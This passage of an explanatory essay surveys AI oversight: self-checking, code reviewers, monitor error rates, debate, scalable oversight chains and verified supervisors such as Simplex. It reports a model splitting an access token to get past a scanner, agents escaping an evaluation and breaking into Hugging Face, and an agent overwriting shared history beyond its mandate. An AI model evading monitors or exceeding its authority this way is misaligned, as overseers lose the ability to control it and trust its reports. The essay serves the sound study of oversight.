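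Programming falls between these cases. One input that makes a program fail proves that it has a bug, and a reviewer can often find such an input without knowing how to write the program. Trębacz and colleagues tested this by limiting how much their reviewer could think. The reviewer still found a large share of the known serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the model had used to write the code. More thinking mostly reduced false alarms. However, an earlier AI reviewer had found the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test leaves out bugs that are hard for this kind of reviewer to see.

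How well a model reviews code also depends on what it can inspect. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines. When OpenAI let GPT-5 read the whole codebase and run programs, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. If a program crashes when the reviewer runs it, the reviewer has evidence that the writer may not have had.

### Models that check their own work

Early experiments on self-correction were discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. GPT-4's score on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89% after two. Some earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to tell the model when to stop revising.

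In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (2024), Kaya Stechly and colleagues compared how well GPT-4 did when it checked its own answers and when a separate program checked them. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points had the same colour. GPT-4 solved 16% of these puzzles at the first attempt. When it checked its own attempts and tried again, it solved 2%, because it often rejected correct colourings, even though checking one only requires comparing the colours of each connected pair. When an ordinary program did the checking, GPT-4 solved nearly 40%.

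These models mostly answered without long reasoning. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that their failure to correct errors was partly habit. Tsui put identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average "blind spot" was 64.5%, meaning that models failed to correct about two thirds of the errors in their own text that they could fix in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models evidently had much of the ability to correct themselves but seldom used it.

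Self-checking can work well with stronger models and a stricter procedure. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang tested it on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*. A model writes and improves a proof, then uses different instructions to grade it and list its errors, and revises it in response. The program accepts a proof only after it passes five checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way, whereas they had scored between 21% and 38% when the best of 32 attempts was picked. The test had only six problems, and the procedure changed more than the checking, so the result doesn't measure how much the checker contributed, but it does show that the failures of 2023 were not a permanent limit.

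OpenAI's code reviewer provides evidence from ordinary work, since the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes the model produced by itself. Programmers altered the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of its comments on code written by people. As thinking time decreased, the reviewer's ability to find known bugs also fell faster on the model's code than on people's code. One would expect both differences if the model has some of the same blind spots when writing and reviewing. For example, a model that misunderstood what the user wanted can easily misunderstand it again when it reviews the result. However, the two kinds of code may also differ in difficulty.

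### Error rates in use

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions taken by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised. It reports that the full monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the unauthorised ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrote the project's shared history to do it. Recognising a destructive command is easier than writing a good program, but working out what a vague request permits is just as hard for the monitor as for the agent, so adding a monitor doesn't reduce that part of the problem. Anthropic's engineers tried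 to fix it by rewording the prompt, but every fix did more harm than good.

Auto mode did much worse in a harsher test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 legitimate ones (20%). The fixed rules kept some actions from reaching the monitor, but it missed 70% even of those that should have reached it. This is a second-hand account of 128 constructed scenarios, and another Claude model did the first round of grading, so the exact numbers may be unreliable. Still, the miss rate seems to depend heavily on which dangerous actions a tester chooses.

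Whether such a monitor is good enough also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a permission request for a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode allowed only six of the commands that testers refused. Testers also became less careful as requests accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is a serious problem for any design that relies on a person to respond to its alarms.

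The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The commands were clearly dangerous, while auto mode's known weakness is with ambiguous consent. The experiment is good evidence that a monitor beats someone clicking through dozens of requests, but it provides little evidence about how a monitor compares with a careful expert. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

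Another of the company's tests gives little evidence that auto mode helps, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without it. On average, only 0.09% of attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded without auto mode, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models when it was on.

OpenAI's reviewer for its Codex agent is a separate agent that checks only actions that would reach outside a sandbox, an isolated area where Codex can work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. The sandbox therefore handled most of the actions,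 without having to judge anyone's intentions.

The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent did more than the user wanted. It also refused 99.3% of cases in which hidden instructions led the agent to run an attacker's code or leak secrets or files. Including deletions and data tampering lowers the second figure to 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. They also warn that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it can't detect harmful actions inside the sandbox.

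### From single actions to whole sessions

A monitor that judges one action at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, while working on a problem, tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked the command because it contained an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

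OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole session as it develops. The monitor checks for signs that the model is working around a restriction, rather than whether a single command is allowed. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than before, though OpenAI gave no detection rate. It judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, and a user with hours of work running there might have considered it more serious than OpenAI did.

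Reading whole sessions with a large model is expensive, so OpenAI went on to combine cheap monitors with costly ones. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, sets out four layers:

- **Activation probes** read the model's internal activity. OpenAI tuned them to miss as little as possible, so they raise many false alarms.
- **A reviewer model** reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
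- **An investigative agent** reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's full history and run code in isolation.
- **An automated investigation** compares the session with network records and other data in sensitive cases, then decides whether to alert a person.

Because the probes might not recognise a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity the probes passed, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains. If the probes overlook the same fault 60 times, the chance that at least one case lands in the sample is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. A fault that happens only once has a 5% chance of being sampled. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer.

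The chain of monitors ends with people. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the most serious alarms page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is a sensible stopping rule because an undecided team pauses the activity by default. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the activity it covered.

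OpenAI tested the layers by replaying its worst known incident. In July 2026, its agents had escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the original break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September, the monitors also caught a model that had reached the internet during training. They raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later.

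The September case is better evidence, because nobody knew in advance what the monitors should find. Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that the replay was OpenAI's own reconstruction and that no independent validation has been published. Neither case shows how often the monitors miss something. Diario TI also notes that OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for the evaluations where the July incident began. That failure came from a decision about where to use the monitors, so making them more accurate would not have fixed it.

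### Keeping the monitor out of training

If a model's rewards depend on what a monitor sees, training can teach the model to satisfy the monitor without serving the monitor's purpose. For this reason, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends hiding the chain of thought from graders, the automated systems that score a model's work during reinforcement learning. This is meant to stop models from learning to evade the monitors that read their reasoning, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

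The rule only stops graders from basing rewards on what a model writes while thinking, so that a separate monitor can still learn something from those thoughts. Graders can still penalise bad behaviour that is visible in the model's actions, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program.

The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI already had a policy against grading reasoning directly when an automated search of its training runs showed that graders had seen the chain of thought in some runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for several of its models. The separation between graders and monitors therefore has to be checked too.

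OpenAI now treats monitorability as a property to measure. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines this as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. On 30 November, the company proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would then need to agree on how to measure misses. Anthropic found that auto mode missed 5.7% of invented attempts to leak data and 17% of real dangerous actions, while the miss rate in the harsher outside test was 81%.

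## Overseers of overseers

A developer can measure how many harmful actions a monitor misses only if someone or something else finds them. That job often goes to another AI system, which can miss things too. This is how the trust regress begins:

1. People can't reliably tell whether system A's work is correct and honest.
2. They therefore add system B to check it.
3. B is a similar system, so people can't reliably tell whether its verdicts are correct and honest either.
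4. B needs a checker for the same reason, and so does that checker.

Adding a module B to check module A still helps if B tends to fail on different cases from A, because a bad result then gets through only when both fail. It also helps if people can judge B's work more easily than A's. Someone who can't tell whether a long program is safe may still be able to confirm B's report that line 212 deletes the customer database. But however long the chain of checkers is, it has to end in something that people trust without another checker.

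### Godzilla and Mega-Godzilla

John Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022) makes the sharpest case against using one AI to oversee another, comparing it to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla from terrorising Tokyo. Even if the mayor's researchers have an answer to every problem anyone raises, the mayor should still expect the plan to destroy the city, because something nobody thought of will go wrong.

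His main argument is that nobody can recover from such an error. People use an AI overseer because they can't spot the relevant problems themselves, so if the overseer misses one, no one is left to notice. The same applies when one AI helps to build the next. If people had a better way to detect bad intentions in the new AI, they would already have used it on the old one.

Readers made several replies in the discussion below the essay:

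- **Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts.** A data centre can store three copies of a file and recover the original when one copy goes bad. The answer to this was that information theory tells engineers which errors a code will catch, and nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Another reader added that safety engineering relies on failures being random and mostly independent.
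- **Hundreds of weak safeguards might work together.** Wentworth replied that an extra safeguard helps only if it can't itself make failure more likely. He also thought that tools good enough to show what happens inside an overseer would make a plan safe with or without the overseer.
- **The chain can start with a policeman.** An ordinary policeman could train a slightly stronger one, and so on, until one of them reports that he can't vouch for the next. Wentworth objected that a chain of 100 creatures has more places to break. The reply was that several interlinked chains could survive a broken link.

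Eli adds in *Utilizing AI for alignment* that researchers already use weak AI systems, such as the one behind Google Search, to work on the safety of stronger ones. This is true, but a researcher can read a search result and discard it. Wentworth was mostly objecting to plans that rely mainly on one AI overseeing another for protection, and he gave most of the plans in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) as examples.

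His argument is convincing when people have to trust the overseer's verdict, but weaker when the overseer produces evidence they can check, such as an input that crashes a program. It also applies only to errors the overseer misses, so its strength depends largely on how often two AI systems fail on the same case.

### Two checkers with the same blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is

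*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

If each misses 10%, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches less than half of the errors that the first missed. Adding more checkers may hardly help. Suppose that 5.3% of errors escape every checker of this kind, and that each checker misses 5% of the rest at random. Each then misses about 10% in total, and two together miss about 5.5%, as in the third row. A hundred such checkers would still miss 5.3%, whereas three independent checkers that each miss 10% would together miss only 0.1%.

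The same problem affects estimates of whether an AI has the right goals. A comment in *Sufficiently many Godzillas as an alignment strategy* points out that a "10% chance of alignment" often means a 10% chance that every AI built in a certain way is aligned and a 90% chance that none is. If the chances were independent, at least one of ten AIs would be aligned 65% of the time, but if the ten are either all aligned or all misaligned, the figure stays at 10%.

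### How alike are models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture.

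A model is more likely to approve the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Suppose a judge marks another model's answers by comparing them with its own, and both get the same 15 out of 100 questions wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge approves nine wrong answers. If they agreed only as often as chance would predict, it would approve five.

The judges in the study overrated models weaker than themselves, but they underrated stronger ones, because a judge that gets a question wrong can't give credit for the right answer. A weak overseer of a strong model has the same problem, and if its scores served as rewards, training could teach the stronger model to repeat the overseer's mistakes.

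Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the fact that two accurate models agree often just because both are right. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For example, two models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree 65% of the time if their errors were independent. If they agree 80% of the time, κ is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance.

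Researchers asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family and 67% for a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar errors.

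Both studies are good evidence that a different company's model is not an independent checker. They don't give a value of ρ for the formula above, because they measure which wrong answers models choose rather than which errors checkers miss. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models look as if they shared an error. The judges had to rely on what they already knew, whereas OpenAI's code reviewer could run programs. Giving checkers different evidence may therefore make them more independent than buying them from different companies would.

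### Helpers that train the next helper

Several designs try to make each overseer's job easy enough for the one below it. In iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed, a person works with copies of a model to produce the answers on which the model then trains. Adding up a list of numbers gives a simple illustration:

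1. The person adds pairs of numbers, and the model learns to imitate the answers.
2. The person receives four numbers and splits them into two pairs. Two copies of the model add one pair each, and the person adds the two results.
3. The model trains on these answers until it can add four numbers directly.
4. The person repeats the process with eight numbers, then 16. After ten rounds, the model can add 1,024 numbers, although the person never added more than two.

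The chain ends with the person's judgement about how to split questions and combine answers. The argument depends on two assumptions: that people can divide a hard question into easier ones, and that several copies working together do better than one. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. But a handwritten program did the splitting in place of a person, and the researchers say the experiments do not show whether people can split up real problems. GPT-5.2 had difficulty with mathematics when it had to find its own way to divide the problems, which suggests that this step can be hard.

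*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a version with an extra check, in which the person and copies of the model inspect the model whenever it changes. Because the person relies on copies of the model for help, any blind spot in the model could also affect the inspection.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes a related method for work that people can't easily grade. It uses a reward model, a network that learns from people's feedback to score an agent's work. To train an agent to write a novel, a user could proceed as follows:

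1. Train simple assistants on the user's own feedback. One summarises plots, another checks spelling and a third assesses how well the prose flows.
2. Have the novel-writing agent produce drafts. The assistants report on each draft, and the user grades it with their help.
3. Train a reward model on these grades, and train the novelist to score well.
4. Use the novelist to help grade an agent with a still harder task.

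The chain of assistants in recursive reward modelling ends with ones that learned only from the user. The method assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that each assistant's task is narrower than the task it helps to evaluate. The user also has to think of every aspect that matters. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, an agent trained to write novels may learn to copy. The paper suggests that one agent could list the aspects and another could look for omissions, but the user would then have to trust those two agents.

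The paper leaves open whether errors accumulate along the chain. Suppose each new agent has a 1% error rate and also inherits some of the previous agent's errors. If it inherits half, the error rate never rises above 2%. If it inherits all of them, the rate reaches 10% after ten agents. If each inherited error causes 1.2 errors in the next agent, the rate after ten agents is 26%.

Some evidence suggests that a trained model need not inherit all its supervisor's errors. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones already specialised in the task. The large models' average score rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% average of the small models that supplied the answers. The gains were larger when the two models' mistakes were less alike. However, these were ordinary language tasks and involved no deception by either model.

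### Debate before a judge

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed setting two AI systems against each other. The systems take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one system has written a long piece of software:

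1. The critic claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The programmer works through the function and shows that it returns the right value.
3. The critic replies that one step uses a library (a collection of ready-made code) that doesn't behave as the programmer says.
4. The programmer cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic claims that the documentation is for a different version.

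The chain ends with a human judge, who only has to check which version of the library is installed and doesn't need to understand the whole program.

The argument for debate assumes that an honest debater can beat a dishonest one. This assumption might fail if the judge finds a false statement more persuasive, or if the debaters work together against the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that cognitive biases undermine the method. The original experiment used a program as the judge instead of a person. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents competed to convince it.

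Irving and colleagues also used the theory of computation to argue that debate lets a judge handle harder problems. A judge with limited time who checks a single proposed answer can handle the class of problems called NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably much larger. But perfect play could require an enormous amount of computing. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest system can win in a realistic number of steps, even if its opponent uses far more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check.

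A debate that examines only parts of an argument can also fail when the honest debater knows the argument is wrong but can't locate the error. Suppose one debater claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to say which, and no one knows a fast way to do that. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

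### A critic who gives probabilities

The 2025 design, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires the critic to find the false claim. It gives the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers a question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says whether Bob's probability was too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. Alice earns points if these imply that his earlier number was wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
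4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing over ten subclaims Alice has made. One is false, but neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. Bob doesn't have to find the false subclaim, because Alice can't benefit from hiding it among the others.

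Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always do about this well against a dishonest Alice without using much more computing than she does, provided she makes only a few subclaims at a time. The bound on Bob's computing includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice needs more favourable conditions. She must be able to answer all her own subclaims, and her argument must be stable, which means small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. For example, suppose a drug works according to two thirds of the studies, and each study has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that errors overturn the majority is at most 4%, however the errors are correlated. A proof with 100 steps is much less stable, because one bad step makes it invalid. If each step has a 1% chance of error, the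 chance of an invalid proof could be as high as 100%.

The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This is a sensible way to fail if the aim is safety, though it may rule out a good deal of mathematics and programming. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters. A July 2026 revision corrects an error that three of the authors found in the main proof of an earlier version.

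Debate also needs support from outside the debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate for an AI that does research inside an AI company. The AI must have become good at debate, and this must make it mostly honest. It must stay honest once it is in use, and its work must tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the link between success at debate and honesty.

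### How long should the chain be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on a chain in which each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If an overseer has a rating of *G* and the model it oversees has a rating of *H*, the chance of successful oversight is

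*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

*p* is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when the overseer is 400 points behind. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the last model is 800 points stronger than the first overseer in general ability, but the task gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal ability. If the first overseer supervises the last model directly, it is 400 points behind. With four steps, each model is 200 points stronger than its overseer, so each overseer is 200 points ahead.

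| Steps | Chance at each step | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Shorter steps are safer, but each extra step adds another chance to fail. In this example, four steps is the best number, and the chain still fails two times out of three. If the task gives the overseer no advantage, a single step is best, but it succeeds only about 1% of the time, and dividing it into two steps lowers that chance slightly.

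The researchers estimated real ratings by having language models play four games. The table gives the estimated success rates when the final model is 400 points stronger in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The overseer's job | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after three rounds | 51.7% |
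| Backdoor Code | Detect hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate had a much higher success rate than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers improved faster with general ability than their opponents did, so the best number of oversight steps grew as the ability gap widened. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved faster, and two steps were best for moderate gaps and one for large gaps.

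These percentages don't estimate how often real oversight would fail. The researchers ran only single steps and multiplied the results, which assumes that a failure at one step doesn't affect the next. Shared blind spots could break that assumption. The models were also instructed to play a part, and they date from 2025 or earlier.

The calculation also makes the large assumption that the stronger model becomes a trusted overseer after each successful step. But catching a model in a game of Mafia doesn't make it trustworthy, and neither does failing to find anything wrong with its code. A real chain would need a procedure between steps, such as further training, to turn a model that people have checked into one they can rely on. The games don't test such a procedure.

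### Guards in a circle

In all these designs, overseers form a chain with a person at one end. The economist Leonid Hurwicz considered another arrangement in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that anyone could trust the guards set to watch a wife. Hurwicz observed that if every guard needs another guard, enforcement seems to require infinitely many guards.

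Three guards may be enough if they form a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Hurwicz added the condition that watching a guard must make that guard honest. One honest guard is then enough. For example, an honest guard 2 keeps guard 1 honest, and guard 1 then keeps guard 3 honest.

However, the circle doesn't explain where the first honest guard comes from. If all three are corrupt, each can ignore the next one's theft, and nothing inside the circle will change that. Three copies of one AI model would be a poor choice of guards, since whatever corrupts one is likely to corrupt them all.

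Hurwicz therefore looked for honesty outside the circle. Some people, whom he called "intervenors", have both the power to correct lower guards and the principles to do it. Self-interest can also lead people to correct officials. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, and in one of his examples, senior judicial officials exposed a bribery ring in an agency partly because it advanced their careers. Debate also relies on self-interest when it rewards one AI for exposing another. But voters can dismiss an official without understanding everything the official did, while a person can judge a debate well only if it ends in a question he or she can answer.

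He also mentioned a way to end the chain without a guardian. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of any car that leaves through the wrong exit. Nobody can bribe such a device, and an engineer can inspect the whole mechanism, but it will also slash the tyres of an ambulance.

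## Simple supervisors that can be verified

A tyre-slashing device can end a chain of guards because an engineer can inspect all of it. Designers of aircraft and robots often want the same from supervisors with harder jobs. They make the supervisor much simpler than the system it controls and try to prove that it keeps the system safe whatever the rest of the system does. Such a proof is a good place to end the trust regress if the supervisor can be made simple enough to verify and the proof covers the dangers that matter.

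### A slow sort behind a fast one

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It combines a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified controller, and a verified switch that selects between them.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, bubble sort, works correctly, but can't prove the same for a much faster one. They can still use the fast program safely:

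1. The fast program may rearrange the list, but the system stops it from adding, deleting or changing any item.
2. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order.
3. If the check fails, or the fast program takes too long, bubble sort does the job.

With 10,000 items, the check takes 9,999 comparisons, whereas bubble sort can take nearly 50 million. The check doesn't depend on how the fast program works, so the final list is correct even if the fast program is full of bugs. The restriction in step 1 is just as necessary as the check, because without it a program could pass by returning 10,000 copies of the same number.

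It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but nobody can say for certain that a steering command is the right one. In physical systems, the switch therefore only checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has new and complex normal flight software and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Sha counts the older laws as simple because engineers understand them well after more than 25 years of use, so trust in them comes partly from experience rather than from a formal proof.

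### When to hit the brakes

Suppose a neural network is driving a car at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The plain controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², after a delay of half a second. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m while braking. It needs 50 m to stop, so the switch has to hand control to the plain controller before the gap falls below that.

In practice the switch must act slightly earlier, because it checks the gap only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the network could accelerate at 3 m/s² in between, the car might be 2 m closer and moving at 20.3 m/s by the next check, so the threshold rises to about 53.4 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method. Engineers find the states from which the plain controller can keep the system safe indefinitely, called recoverable states,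 and then shrink that set by the most the system could change in one time step.

The switch needs only the speed, the gap and a formula. It has no route and can't read road signs or overtake. The network can be however complicated its designers like, because the safety argument doesn't depend on what the network does while the gap is large enough. Like the overriding wires in Brooks's robot, the switch follows a fixed priority, but here a calculation determines when it must act.

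The plain controller doesn't have to perform well either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, which stops fighter pilots from flying into the ground. Its plain controller is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. But the design needs an action that leaves the system safe. A car can usually stop, whereas a software agent that stops halfway through moving a database to a new server may leave the database in a worse state than before.

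If the backup is itself a neural network, proving in advance that it works may be impractical. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. In one of its case studies, neural networks guide groups of F-16s and sometimes issue unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

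The switch also runs on a computer that can fail. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the plain controller and the switch execute correctly, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the capable controller. Sha says engineers must verify that faults elsewhere can't corrupt the simple parts, that these parts run on time, and that they work despite the expected faults. The problem of what to trust therefore continues into the operating system and the hardware, but each question there is much narrower than whether a neural network drives well.

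### Events that a supervisor can't prevent

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, developed a general theory of such supervisors for systems that change through separate events, such as machines starting and finishing jobs. The supervisor observes the events and can forbid some of them, but can't make any event happen. The events it can't forbid are called uncontrollable. Lima (2002), in *Supervisory Control*, gives faults, high-priority events and hardware limits as examples.

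A supervisor may still be able to prevent an uncontrollable event if it acts early enough. Suppose machine A puts each finished part on a shelf with room for one, machine B takes parts from the shelf, and the shelf must never overflow. The supervisor can't stop A from finishing a part, but it can forbid A to start one while the shelf is full.

The sequence "A starts, A finishes, A starts" obeys this rule, since the shelf holds only one part. However, A might now finish again before B has taken the first part, and the supervisor could not prevent the overflow. It therefore has to forbid A's second start until the shelf is empty.

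In symbols, let *L* be the set of all event sequences that the system can produce, and *K* the set of permitted ones, including their beginnings. *K* is controllable if, for every sequence *s* in *K* and every uncontrollable event *u*,

if *su* is in *L*, then *su* is also in *K*.

In other words, no uncontrollable event can take the system from permitted behaviour to forbidden behaviour. The rule about the shelf fails this test. Ramadge and Wonham reduce the designer's problem to finding the largest controllable set of sequences within the permitted set, so that the supervisor forbids no more than it has to. In this example, that set contains the sequences where A starts only when the shelf is empty.

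A supervisor that is easy to compute isn't necessarily small. *On the Control of Discrete-Event Dynamical Systems* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) showed that finding a supervisor is easy when it can observe everything, but finding the one with the fewest states is intractable, meaning that the computation required can grow too quickly with the size of the problem to be practical. Finding any supervisor is also intractable in general when it observes the system imperfectly.

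### Shields for learning agents

Learning by trial and error is dangerous if some mistakes are irreversible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a supervisor called a shield, which either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent picks it.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes a valve and tries to save energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The tank must never overflow or run dry. A program computes the shield before learning begins:

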